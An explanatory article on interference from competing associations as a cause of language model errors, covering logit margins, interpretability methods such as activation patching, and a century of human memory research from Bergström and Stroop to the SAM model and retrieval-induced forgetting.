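# Interference from competing associations as a cause of language model errors

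## Missing knowledge, weak cues and competing answers

Interference is an explanation of language model errors in which a model can hold the right answer to a question and still give a wrong one, because another learned association gives the wrong answer more support. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, and people use its predictions as answers. An association is any learned link by which one piece of content raises the support for another, as "Eiffel Tower" does for "Paris". Such links are most of what makes the answers good, but occasionally an irrelevant one causes an error. This is a common explanation for why some models say 9.11 is larger than 9.8, since 9.11 does come later when the numbers are read as dates.

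The term "interference" comes from the psychology of memory, where researchers have long distinguished what a person has stored in memory from what they can recall at a given moment. This is the sense that applies to errors of recall. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in an unrelated sense from the study of neural networks, for the noise that arises when a network packs more features into a space than the space has dimensions.

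An error that looks like interference may have one of two other causes. The model may never have learned the answer, or it may have learned the answer but not recalled it because the question was a poor cue. Telling these three causes apart requires some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer.

### From scores to an answer

A model works on tokens, units of text that can be a whole word or a fragment of one. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a tool for showing non-specialists the inside of a model. For the next position in a text the model computes one number per token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_a$ is the logit of answer $a$, then

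$$P(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

where the sum runs over all candidates. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out, so a logit of 4 means nothing by itself. Distances between logits are what count. The distance between two answers is their margin, and it equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because the sum at the bottom of the fraction cancels:

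$$\log P(a) - \log P(b) = z_a - z_b$$

Each unit of margin multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 2.7. Other candidates have no effect on it. They do affect the probabilities themselves, and an answer can become more probable merely because some third candidate fell. (When an answer is several tokens long, the probabilities of its tokens multiply, and the margin is the difference between the two summed log-probabilities.)

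The model computes its logits through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, which the layers add to through attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. MLP blocks work on one position at a time. They consist of neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector in proportion to how strongly it responds to some pattern in the stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits.

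Since the components all act by addition, the logits split into a sum of contributions from each head and MLP block. A normalisation step just before the final matrix complicates this a little, and researchers usually treat its scale as a constant. Ferrando and colleagues show that the difference between two logits splits in the same way, which gives every component a signed contribution to the margin. Answers therefore "compete" in a fairly literal sense. Some parts of the network raise the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome", others lower it, and the total determines which answer scores higher.

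### Reading a network and intervening on it

Two of the standard methods read the network's internal state without changing it. The logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the final conversion to output early. *What do your logits know?* (2026) defines the result as the model's prediction on the assumption that nothing more enters the stream. Readings from early layers are often gibberish because the state there is not yet in the format of the output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover information from an internal state, such as how many times the letter p occurs in a word. If the probe succeeds on words it was not trained on, the state contains that information. This success does not show that the network uses the information, a shortfall that van Duijn and colleagues call the causal gap.

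The other two methods intervene in the network. In ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero or an average and see what changes. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can put a network into states that never occur in normal operation, and that other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, which hides its role.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first, saves the state at one layer and one position, and runs the second with that state pasted into the same place. If the output moves from Rome to Paris, the pasted state was enough to produce the difference. A common measure is the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores:

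$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here "clean" is the run that gives the target answer, "corrupted" is the run that does not, and $P$ is the probability of that answer. A value of zero means the patch had no effect, and a value of one means it fully restored the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes copying from the clean run into the corrupted one, which tests what restores a behaviour, from copying the other way, which tests what breaks it. Claiming that interference caused an error implies that the error would go away without it, so the restoring direction tests that claim more directly.

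### Three explanations of one wrong answer

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about which "famous band" made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk. The right answer is Oasis. Suppose a model names some other band.

The first possibility is ignorance, where the model has no usable information favouring Oasis, however the question is worded. The second is a weak cue, where the model has the information but needs a different wording to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues describe models that can name the club where Oasis first played but fail to name the band when given the club. This can happen without a strong rival answer. The third is interference, where the question does bring up Oasis but a competitor has more support. A competitor is a wrong answer strongly supported by an association irrelevant to the question. For example,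 the words "famous band" alone may be enough to favour the Beatles. Weak cues and interference both produce recall failures, which are errors on something the model has stored.

Whether an error comes from missing knowledge, a weak cue or a competing answer, the wrong answer has outscored the right one. This is because a model outputs whichever answer scores highest, setting aside the randomness that many systems add when they pick a token. Measuring the margin by which the wrong answer led therefore only confirms that an error occurred and doesn't identify competition as its cause.

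Attributing an error to interference also requires a counterfactual claim that the model would have given the right answer if the source of the competing answer's support had been weaker and everything else had stayed the same. This can be true only if the right answer has some support of its own and the competitor's support comes from something that could in principle be removed.

A toy case makes the difference visible. Let there be twenty candidate answers. In the interference version the right answer has a logit of 4, one competitor has 5 and the remaining eighteen have 1 each. In the ignorance version the competitor again has 5, but the right answer sits at 1 with the rest. In the weak-cue version all twenty have 1 under the present wording, and the right answer would have 4 under a different wording. Rewording, let us say, changes nothing in the other two versions. The right answer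 then has these probabilities:

| | As asked | Competitor lowered to 1 | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Ignorance | 0.014 | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| Weak cue | 0.05 | 0.05 (nothing to lower) | 0.51 |

With the competitor removed, the right answer becomes the most probable one in the interference version. In the ignorance version it reaches only 0.05, which is chance. Removing the competitor raises the right answer's probability in both versions because the competitor's share is redistributed among the remaining answers. The increase was actually larger under ignorance (3.7 times, against 2.4 under interference), so a rise in the right answer's probability is poor evidence of interference. The two versions differ in how probable the right answer is relative to the eighteen bystanders, a ratio the competitor does not affect. Under interference the right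 answer was already about twenty times as probable as any bystander, while under ignorance it was only as probable as each of them.

These causes can combine, and probably often do. If a competitor with a logit of 5 is added to the weak-cue version, neither repair is enough alone. Removing the competitor leaves the right answer with a probability of 0.05, and rewording the prompt raises it only to 0.22, but doing both raises it to 0.51. Interference can also be weak. A right answer with a logit of 2 instead of 4 would come first after the removal, but with a probability of only 0.13. These calculations lower one score while leaving the others unchanged, which seldom happens in real networks. Deleting a sentence from a prompt or ablating some neurons can also reduce support for the right answer.

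### Why a visible contest is not enough

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters questions such as how many i's there are in "distribution". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. Yet probes recovered the right count from the model's internal state at the word's last token with over 80 per cent accuracy in most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. This is evidence that the models did not fail simply because they didn't know the letters.

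Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to trace much of the error to the model's last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, which answers "1" to nearly everything, the final layer's attention heads shifted the output about 9 percentage points away from the correct count, and the final MLP block shifted it about 8 more. They call this structured interference.

It may be, but the measure of suppression is the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of the right one, computed over questions that the model got wrong. On such questions the difference has to be positive at the end. It is close to zero in the early layers, where the lens assigns hardly any probability to either number, so it had to grow somewhere. The lateness of the growth is a real finding, but the growth itself only reflects the fact that the model answered wrongly. The probes also leave the question open, because their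 accuracy drops at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, and some of the information may never arrive there in usable form.

Activation patching gives firmer but limited evidence. Pasting the state of one final-layer attention head from a clean run into a corrupted one weakened Qwen2.5-3B's preference for the right count by 10 to 15 per cent on the restoration scale, which suggests that the head works against the right answer. Switching off the late components and checking whether the right count appears, rather than another default such as "2", would settle the matter. The paper doesn't test any repair, so its errors are good candidates for interference but not confirmed cases.

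### What each diagnosis calls for

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A model that lacks a fact needs more training data, a larger model or a document to consult. Failing these, it should admit that it has no answer. The two recall failures, weak cues and competing answers, require better access to what the model has already learned. Calderon and colleagues make the same distinction. They assign missing facts to the first and most expensive stage of training, and unreachable facts to later training or to letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

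Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, ran a small test of the difference between lacking an answer and getting a known answer wrong. They sampled six answers to each question from each of three models with seven to nine billion parameters, and separated the questions that a model never got right from those it always got right. They changed the prompt around the second group until the model got some of those questions wrong too, then added an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, regardless of anything wrong with the text. Depending on the model and the prompt, the instruction corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors on questions that the model could answer, and between 0.8 and 3.2 per cent of the errors on questions that it could not. Part of this gap comes from the sorting, since a model that has failed a question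 six times is unlikely to get it right on the next attempt. Even so, the low correction rate on questions the models could not answer suggests that a better prompt does little to make up for missing knowledge.

The experiment does not separate weak cues from interference, and it was not meant to. In its harshest version, three question-and-answer pairs with false answers came before the real question. Those pairs are a plausible source of interference, which would persist if the question were reworded but disappear if the pairs were deleted. The mildest version is harder to interpret. Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean when three ordinary examples came first, but it placed the trench in the Pacific when given a single example and a request for factual, precise answers. The change could mean that the new prompt was a poorer cue for the stored fact, or that the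 fact was still well supported but a general link between ocean trenches and the Pacific overtook it.

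## Competition between memories in human recall

The cause is similarly uncertain when people forget. Someone who fails to recall a word learned yesterday may have lost the memory, may need a better reminder, or may keep recalling another word instead. Psychologists have been trying to tell these cases apart for over a century.

### From decay to competition

In *Interference theory*, a history of the field, MacLeod credits John Bergström with the first experiments on interference in memory, in 1893 and 1894. Bergström timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles according to the word or picture on each card. They then sorted the reshuffled deck again, with the piles in new locations. The second sort took considerably longer, and people often put cards where they had belonged the first time. Fatigue could also have slowed them down, so Bergström ran a control condition in which the second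 deck had different words or pictures. There the second sort took hardly longer than the first. Since both conditions involved the same amount of work, this suggests that the habit learned in the first sort, rather than fatigue, caused the delay.

Most psychologists still thought of forgetting as fading. In 1932 John McGeoch objected that time alone does not explain forgetting, and that something must happen during that time to cause it. He relied a good deal on a 1924 experiment by Jenkins and Dallenbach, in which two students living in a laboratory forgot far less after sleeping than after staying awake. This evidence was suggestive at best, because the experiment had only two subjects and sleep may help stabilize a memory as well as protect it from new material.

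McGeoch's own theory gave two causes of failed recall, which correspond closely to interference and weak cues. In the first, response competition, a person has learned several responses to one cue, and the unwanted ones block the wanted one. McGeoch described the second as "a lack of the proper eliciting stimulus", which can make recall fail even when nothing learned since has displaced the memory.

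The competing response can be newer or older than the one a person is trying to recall. *Interference and Forgetting*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a friend who changes her name when she marries. If learning her married name makes it harder to recall her maiden name, that is retroactive interference. If the maiden name makes it harder to recall the married name, that is proactive interference.

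### Competition and unlearning

In 1940 Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin had people learn two similar lists and then relearn the first. They varied the number of practice trials on the second list and counted intrusions, which are errors where someone gives a competing item from the second list instead of the correct one from the first. More practice on the second list increased forgetting of the first, but at high levels of practice intrusions became rarer. If competition were the only cause of forgetting, intrusions should have increased too.

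Melton and Irwin concluded that there was a second process, which they called unlearning. While people learn the second list, first-list responses keep coming to mind. These responses are now wrong and earn no reward, so they weaken.

Counting intrusions underestimates competition between memories. Benton Underwood suggested in 1945 that people also need to keep track of which list a response came from. After a lot of practice on the second list, a person may think of the wrong word, recognise where it came from and say nothing. The experimenter then records a blank, even though a competing word caused it.

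Barnes and Underwood (1959) tried to get around this by asking for both responses. In their A-B, A-C design, people first learned to answer each cue, A, with a response, B, and then learned a new response, C, to the same cue. Briggs had used the design in 1954 but asked only for the first response that came to mind. B answers became rarer as people practiced C, which could mean either that B was weakening or only that C came to mind first. Barnes and Underwood's participants could write down C and then still give B. Delprato (1968), in *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall*, explains that without time pressure, confusion between lists and the temporary dominance of a wrong response should matter little in such tests, so researchers count the remaining loss as unlearning.

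Recall of C rose with practice and recall of B fell, so B had become harder to produce even when people did not have to choose between the two. Barnes and Underwood did not think B had gone from memory. They compared the effect to extinction in animals, where a response that no longer brings a reward stops appearing but can come back later. There was already some evidence of this in people. In an experiment Underwood published in 1948, people recalled the second list better than the first after five hours. After two days, recall of the second list had fallen to the level of the first, which had not dropped.

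### Available and accessible memories

None of these experiments directly measures how much a person still has stored when recall fails. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) showed in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* that it can be a great deal. They played recorded lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed the results of 929 of them. A category name came before each group of one, two or four words, as in "four-footed animals: cow, rat". The students had to remember the words but not the category names. Half then wrote down what they could recall on blank numbered lines, and the other half did so on sheets printed with the category names.

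Both halves had heard the same material under the same conditions, so on average they had the same words in memory when the test began. Students given the category names recalled more words from all nine kinds of list, although for one short list the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The names helped most with the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students recalled about 16 words without them and about 35 with them. The students who had started with blank lines were then given the category names, and they recalled more words than before on eight of the nine lists, though never as many as the students who had the names from the start.

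Tulving and Pearlstone checked whether the students had just guessed common members of each category, using the list with the smallest reliable difference between the groups. Students with category names wrote down 3.1 more words on average than students without them. Judging by how often people produce the listed words when they free-associate to the category, guessing should have added 0.16 correct words, but the actual gain was 1.7.

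The category names mostly kept students from missing whole categories. Once students had recalled at least one word from a category, they recalled an average of 2.32 words from it on the lists with two or four words per category, with or without the printed name.

Tulving and Pearlstone called stored words "available" and the words a person could recall under given conditions "accessible." Their experiment is good evidence that weak cues can cause recall to fail, but not that interference can. They did not vary the strength of any competing memory, so people who were given no category names might have missed whole categories either because other categories interfered or because they had no cue for them.

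### Interference from earlier learning

Until the 1950s, research on interference concentrated on how new learning disrupts memory of older material. In 1957, Underwood examined the reverse effect by collecting studies in which people learned a list and tried to recall it 24 hours later. The more lists they had learned beforehand, the less they recalled of the last one. Underwood estimated that earlier figures for forgetting were perhaps three times too high, because the people in those experiments had nearly always learned several lists. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who produced the classic forgetting curve in 1885 by testing himself, had learned a huge number of lists.

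Earlier learning can greatly reduce recall of new material. Encyclopedia.pub, an online encyclopedia, describes an experiment in which people studied ten pairs of adjectives until they could recall eight. Two days later they remembered close to 70 per cent. People who had learned another list the day before remembered 40 per cent of the new one, and those on their third list remembered 25 per cent. Everyone had to reach the same standard on each list, so poor initial learning probably does not explain the difference.

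Proactive interference can also occur within seconds. In 1959 Peterson and Peterson asked people to remember three consonants while counting backwards, and found that recall fell from almost perfect to below 10 per cent within 18 seconds. Keppel and Underwood (1962) examined the first few trials separately and found that even one earlier item severely impaired recall, suggesting that interference contributed to what had looked like rapid decay.

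If earlier items cause the forgetting, people should forget less when the new items are different, and Wickens, Born and Allen reported in 1963 that they do. In what became the standard version of the experiment, people get three trials with three items of one kind, such as fruits, and recall gets worse from one trial to the next. On the fourth trial, some people get three more fruits and others get three animals. People recall the animals much better. Wickens called this improvement release from proactive interference.

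An experiment by Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle in 1972 showed that release can happen during recall. Researchers had at first assumed that it happened during learning, in which case the animals might simply have been easier to learn because they were new. In the experiment, people saw three sets of outdoor games and then a set of indoor games, and did not notice the change unless someone pointed it out. Telling them about it improved their recall of the fourth set, whether they were told before studying it or just before recalling it. A hint given after study could not change how they had learned the words, so it must have helped them search for indoor games and leave the outdoor ones aside. This is among the clearest evidence of competition during recall in humans.

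### More facts, slower retrieval

Competition can also slow people down without making them wrong. *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) describes an experiment in which people memorised 26 sentences of the form "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each location appeared in one, two or three sentences. Participants drilled until their recall was perfect, then saw sentences on a screen and decided as fast as they could whether they had studied each one.

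Participants took an average of 1.17 seconds to recognise a sentence whose location appeared in no other sentence, 1.20 seconds when the location appeared in two sentences and 1.25 seconds when it appeared in three. When both the person and the location appeared in three sentences, the average was 1.36 seconds. Participants took about a tenth of a second longer to reject sentences they had not studied, and these times showed the same pattern. This result, which Anderson first reported in 1974, is known as the fan effect, after the links that fan out from a concept. According to *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity* (2026), the standard explanation is still that activation spreads from each concept along its links, and that more links leave less activation for each.

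The relative strength of the links mattered more than their number. Anderson compared a fact that was one of two about a person with a fact that was one of four, giving each fact half of all the practice on that person. The number of facts then had little or no effect. When people had studied a fact four times, they recognised it more slowly if they had studied the one competing fact eight times rather than twice.

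The effect extends to facts people already knew. Lewis and Anderson taught people invented facts about famous figures, for example that Napoleon was from India, and then asked them to verify true ones. The more invented facts people had learned about a figure, the longer they took to confirm a true fact. They were also slower when the test mixed true and invented facts than when it contained only true ones.

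Experts are not the slowest people to recall facts about their own subject, because long practice reduces the fan effect, the slowing of recall as more facts are associated with a concept. Anderson found that people took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds to confirm the same of the less famous Birch Bayh, although they presumably knew many more facts about Kennedy. A large number of associations therefore does not by itself predict poor recall, and we should not expect a language model to do worst on the topics most common in its training data.

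### The ratio rule

Raaijmakers and Shiffrin (1981), in *Search of Associative Memory*, turned the idea of competition into a mathematical model known as SAM. Recall in SAM is a repeated search. A cue draws one stored item at random, with stronger items more likely to come up. If $S(q,i)$ is the strength of the link between cue $q$ and item $i$, the chance of drawing that item is

$$P(i \mid q) = \frac{S(q,i)}{\sum_j S(q,j)}$$

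where the sum runs over all the items that the cue could bring up. Suppose that the old response B has a strength of 3 and some unrelated item has a strength of 1. The new response C starts at 0 and grows with practice, while B stays exactly as it was.

| Strength of C | Chance of drawing B in one try | Chance of drawing B at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
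| 8 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

B becomes harder to recall even though its own link is as strong as before. This weakens the apparent evidence for unlearning in Barnes and Underwood's experiment. Asking for both responses gives people more tries, but C can still come up on each one, and in SAM, people give up after a certain number of failures. MacLeod notes that a 1988 extension of SAM by Mensink and Raaijmakers reproduced the rise in C and the fall in B through the growing strength of C. If people never gave up, the difference would disappear, since twenty tries with a 0.25 chance each would almost certainly produce B. How much of the loss is due to unlearning therefore depends partly on when people stop searching.

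When a person uses more than one cue, SAM multiplies an item's strengths to all of them before taking the ratio, which favours items that fit every cue. Suppose the person also thinks back to the room where they learned the first list, and that this cue has a strength of 4 to B, 0.5 to C and 1 to the unrelated item. With C at its strongest, the products are 12, 4 and 1, and the chance of drawing B rises from 0.25 to 0.71. Similarly, Bilodeau and Schlosberg found in 1951 that people recalled a first list better if they had learned the second in a different room.

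Drawing an item is still not enough to recall it. SAM has a second step, in which the person recovers the word from the stored item with probability

$$1 - e^{-S(q,i)}$$

Once an item has been drawn from memory, the chance that the person can name it depends on the item's own strength, so removing competitors does not change it. At a strength of 3, the chance is 0.95. An item with a strength of 0.1 and no competitors would be drawn every time, but the person could name it only about one time in ten.

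Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014) explain in *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting* that, in the SAM model, one cue can fail to retrieve a memory that has not weakened. Other psychologists argue that the brain actively suppresses competing memories. They cite retrieval-induced forgetting, in which practising some members of a category makes the others harder to recall.

The ratio rule is mathematically the same as softmax if each logit is the logarithm of a strength, $z_i = \ln S(q,i)$. C's lead over B in the last row of the table is then a logit margin of $\ln(8/3)$, or about 0.98. Multiplying strengths across cues becomes adding logits, much as the parts of a network add their contributions to an answer's score. As with a language model's answers, a third item does not change the ratio between the probabilities of two others.

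This correspondence makes it easier to apply ideas from one field to the other, but it is not evidence that people and language models retrieve facts in the same way. Any set of probabilities above zero can be written in softmax form, whatever process produced it. A strength in SAM represents a stored link between a cue and a memory, while a logit results from everything the network computed, including grammar and style as well as facts. SAM also lets a person draw the wrong item, reject it, search again and eventually leave a blank. A language model cannot do this while choosing a single token. It has to output a token, even if that token is the start of "I don't know". And if the model always outputs its top-scoring answer, it will never output B when B has a probability of 0.25 and C has 0.67, whereas a person in SAM would draw B a quarter of the time.

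### Signatures of competition

Competition between memories causes systematic intrusions, in which a person recalls a competing item instead of the correct one. Bugelski found in 1948 that words from a first list still appeared as errors when people had reached their tenth. Random guessing would not produce this pattern, but ignorance could, since a person who had learned only the competing word would also answer with it. Melton and Irwin's results show that a competitor can also impair recall without appearing in the answer, so a lack of intrusions does not rule out competition. Language models have fewer ways to leave an answer blank than people do, so intrusions may be a more sensitive sign of competition in them.

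Errors or delays should also increase as the competitor gets stronger, if the target's strength stays fixed. Anderson tested this directly by comparing a competitor studied eight times with one studied twice. The test is harder to run on a language model because more training on one fact can alter others. Researchers who can run it still need to check that the right answer has support of its own.

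The third sign of interference is that a person who failed to recall something can recall it when given a new cue. This alone shows only that the person knew the answer, because a better cue can also help people recall a memory that had no competitor. To point to interference, the cue has to distinguish the target from its competitor without giving the answer away, as the hint about indoor games did.

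Another way to remove competition is to leave the competing item out of the answer choices. In 1978 Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a car accident and then asked a question that mentioned the wrong road sign, such as a stop sign where the slides had shown a yield sign. People who had heard the misleading question were more likely to pick the wrong sign when given a choice between the two. Loftus took this to mean that the question had altered the memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) repeated the test but had people choose between the original item and a new one that nobody had mentioned. They found no evidence that the misleading question had impaired memory for the original when the suggested item was not a choice.

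## Habitual responses and the dispute over inhibition

An experimenter can leave a competing answer off a list of choices, as McCloskey and Zaragoza did, but people can't set a habit aside as easily. Reading is the standard example, because fluent readers can hardly look at a printed word without reading it, even when asked to do something else with it. Psychologists have used reading since the 1930s to study what happens when a strong habit and a weaker skill lead to different answers.

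### Naming colours and reading words

Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, asked 100 students to name the colours of 100 solid squares, which took them 63.3 seconds on average. The same students took 110.3 seconds, or 74 per cent longer, to name the ink colours of 100 words that each spelled a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. When 70 students instead read such words aloud and ignored the ink, they took only 2.3 seconds longer per hundred words than when the same words were printed in black, a difference too small to be reliable.

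Later experiments timed the response to each word separately. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, put the typical delay from a conflicting word at about 100 milliseconds, on top of the 550 to 650 that people need to name a colour. A matching word speeds them up by 20 to 50 milliseconds. People usually still name the right colour when the word conflicts, so the competing word mainly slows them down.

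Colour words interfere with colour naming, and this seems to depend more on practice than on speed. People read a colour word in only 350 to 450 milliseconds, but Glaser and Glaser found in 1982 that a colour did not slow reading even when it appeared up to 400 milliseconds before the word. In a 1988 experiment, MacLeod and Dunbar taught people to use colour words as names for unfamiliar shapes. After one day of training, a conflicting ink colour slowed shape naming, but the shapes had no effect on colour naming. After 20 days, the pattern had reversed.

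Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network to explain these results. One pathway runs from ink colours to spoken responses and another runs from words to the same responses. They trained the network on words ten times as often as on colours, which gave the word pathway stronger connections. Two more units represent the instructions "name the colour" and "read the word". A unit in the middle of either pathway has the activation

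$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $x$ is its total input. Each of these units has a built-in bias of −4, which makes it fairly unresponsive, and an instruction cancels the bias in the pathway it selects. After training, a red patch adds 2.20 to the input of its unit and the word RED adds 2.63. The activations are then as follows:

| | Pathway selected | Pathway not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Colour unit | 0.90 | 0.14 |
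| Word unit | 0.93 | 0.20 |

When the task is to name the colour, the colour unit reaches 0.90 and the word unit 0.20. The response is still the colour, but the word unit is active enough to delay it. When the task is to read the word, the colour unit reaches only 0.14 and has weaker connections to the responses than the word unit does, so the ink colour has almost no effect.

In this network, the instruction to name the ink colour makes the colour pathway more responsive and leaves the word pathway at its resting level, even when the word and the ink disagree. The network does have negative connections, through which the word GREEN counts against the response "red", but those are part of what the word pathway learned. Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether human attention mainly excites the relevant pathway or inhibits the other one, and they suspected it does some of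 both. Still, the network reproduces the Stroop effect without a mechanism for suppressing misleading words, so the effect by itself is not evidence that people have one.

### Slips of habit

If neither instruction were active, the word unit would be at 0.20 and the colour unit at 0.14, so the network would favour the word. Something similar seems to happen when people's attention lapses. The psychologist James Reason asked people to keep diaries of their everyday mistakes, and many of the entries were action slips, in which a practised routine takes over from what the person meant to do. Someone who meant to stop at a shop, for example, drives straight home. Such slips tend to occur in familiar places when people are thinking about something else.

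Psychologists had noticed much earlier that habits persist. Stroop cites work from 1892 by Hugo Münsterberg, who changed small routines such as how he took his watch out of his pocket. Münsterberg concluded that a new habit can run automatically while some effect of the old one remains.

Ignorance is an unlikely cause of an action slip. A driver who goes straight home instead of stopping at a shop as planned can still say on arrival where they had meant to stop. A weak cue is harder to rule out. The habit of driving home may have overpowered an intention that was still active, or nothing at the turning may have reminded the driver of the shop. Diaries in which people record their own slips can't distinguish between these explanations, and they omit slips that nobody noticed.

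### Comparing decimals

A whole number with more digits is larger than one with fewer. Many children apply this rule to decimals and judge 1.45 larger than 1.5 because 45 is larger than 5. (Some language models make a similar error, though possibly for other reasons.) In *Inhibitory control and decimal number comparison in school-aged children*, Roell, Viarouge and colleagues (2017) asked whether children who get such comparisons right do so by suppressing the rule.

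They used negative priming, a method based on the idea that people who suppress a rule to answer one question should be slower to use it on the next. In the first experiment, 24 seventh graders in Paris, aged about 12, answered questions in pairs. The first question in each pair was either a conflicting comparison, such as 4.5 with 4.233, or a neutral one, such as 8.1 with 8.5. The second was always a comparison like 7.899 with 7.4, where the rule gives the right answer.

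The children got 89 per cent of the conflicting comparisons right and 98 per cent of the neutral ones. They took 1,159 milliseconds on the conflicting comparisons and 1,004 on the neutral ones. On the second question, they took 1,146 milliseconds after a conflicting comparison and 1,067 after a neutral one. The effect size for this 79-millisecond difference (Cohen's d, the difference divided by its spread) was 0.79, which is large by the usual standards. They got 98 per cent of the second questions right in both cases.

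In a second experiment, 37 other children from the same school judged which of two lines was longer instead of answering the second question. They took 1,423 milliseconds after a conflicting decimal comparison, compared with 1,230 after a neutral one (d = 0.77), and their accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent (d = 0.64). Roell and colleagues concluded that children have to suppress the printed length of a decimal as well as the rule about digits.

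In *Evidence for a visuospatial bias in decimal number comparison*, Roell, Viarouge and colleagues (2019) tested whether any hard question slows people down on the next one. After comparing decimals, 51 seventh graders and 48 university students compared either the lengths of two lines or the brightness of two circles. Conflicting decimals slowed the comparison of lines but not of circles, so the delay was not a general after-effect of difficulty. The delay appeared when the two age groups were analysed together, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them. However, it was small, at 41 milliseconds in the seventh graders and 11 in the students. In 2017, children of about the same age had shown a delay of more than 190 milliseconds in nearly the same task, so the true size of the effect is quite uncertain.

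Both studies examine how children succeed, because the researchers excluded children who scored at chance and analysed the second answer only when the first was correct. In their pre-tests, children below seventh grade scored at chance on the conflicting comparisons. Roell and colleagues suggest that teachers may mistake a failure to suppress the rule for a failure to understand decimals. This may be true of some children, but others may not have learned what the digits after the decimal point mean, and these experiments did not test the children who got the answers wrong.

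### Negative priming without suppression

MacLeod, Dodd and colleagues (2003), in *In Opposition to Inhibition*, argue that psychologists too often use "inhibition" both for a loss of performance and for its supposed cause. They prefer to call the loss "interference", which leaves its explanation open. They also doubt that inhibition between neurons supports theories of inhibition in thought, such as the idea that one memory suppresses another.

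One explanation of negative priming relies on memory for the previous trial. People automatically recall what they have just done, which usually helps. But if they now need to choose something they have just rejected, the memory conflicts with the current task, and resolving the conflict takes time.

In the usual version of the task, people see a red word and a white word and name the red one. They are slower to name a red word if they ignored it earlier when it was white. MacLeod and colleagues had people alternate between naming the red word and naming the white word, so that an ignored white word was still white when they had to name it, and the delay disappeared. If people suppressed the words they ignored, they should have been slow in both versions.

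The same explanation could apply to the decimal experiments. A child who has just rejected the longer number may hesitate when the longer number, or the longer line, is the right choice. Brightness would cause no such conflict, so the comparison with circles does not distinguish suppression from memory. The experiments are good evidence that length competes with the value of a decimal, but weaker evidence that children who answer correctly suppress the influence of length.

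### Retrieval-induced forgetting

The case for suppression is stronger in memory research, starting with *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (Anderson, Bjork and Bjork, 1994). (This is Michael Anderson, not the Anderson who studied the fan effect.) The researchers had 36 students study eight categories of six words each, in pairs such as "Fruit Orange". The students then practised recalling three words from each of four categories, three times per word, with the category and the word's first two letters as a cue. After 20 minutes of unrelated reasoning problems, they took a surprise test in which they saw each category name and wrote down all the words they remembered from it.

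The students recalled 73.6 per cent of the practised words, 48.4 per cent of the words in categories they had not practised, and only 37.5 per cent of the unpractised words in the practised categories. Practising some words in a category, such as "orange", had apparently made the others, such as "banana", harder to recall.

The ratio rule from SAM, the model of memory search by Raaijmakers and Shiffrin, predicts a loss of this kind without any suppression. Suppose a category has six words of equal strength $s$ and practice doubles the strength of three. An unpractised word's share of the total falls from $s/6s$ to $s/9s$, a loss of one third. The size of $s$ makes no difference, so common and uncommon words should lose the same proportion. Anderson and colleagues had used common examples in half the categories and uncommon ones in the other half, and the percentages recalled were as follows:

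| | Practised words | Unpractised words, practised category | Words in unpractised categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common examples | 81.0 | 40.3 | 56.0 |
| Uncommon examples | 66.2 | 34.7 | 41.0 |

The common words lost 28 per cent of their baseline and the uncommon ones 15 per cent. This difference is hard to explain with the ratio rule, but it makes sense if people suppress whatever gets in the way during practice, because "banana" comes to mind more readily than a rarer fruit when someone is trying to recall "orange". In a further experiment, the researchers controlled the order in which students recalled the words, in case the practised words were coming out first and crowding out the rest, but the loss remained.

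### Suppression, blocking or a change of context

Blocking is the main rival explanation. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Influence of Item Competitive Strength and Inhibition Ability on Retrieval‐Induced Forgetting*, attribute it to Raaijmakers and Jakab, among others. On this view, practice strengthens the link from "fruit" to "orange", which then obstructs recall of "banana" during the final test, while "banana" and its link to "fruit" are unchanged. On the suppression view, practice weakens the memory of "banana" itself.

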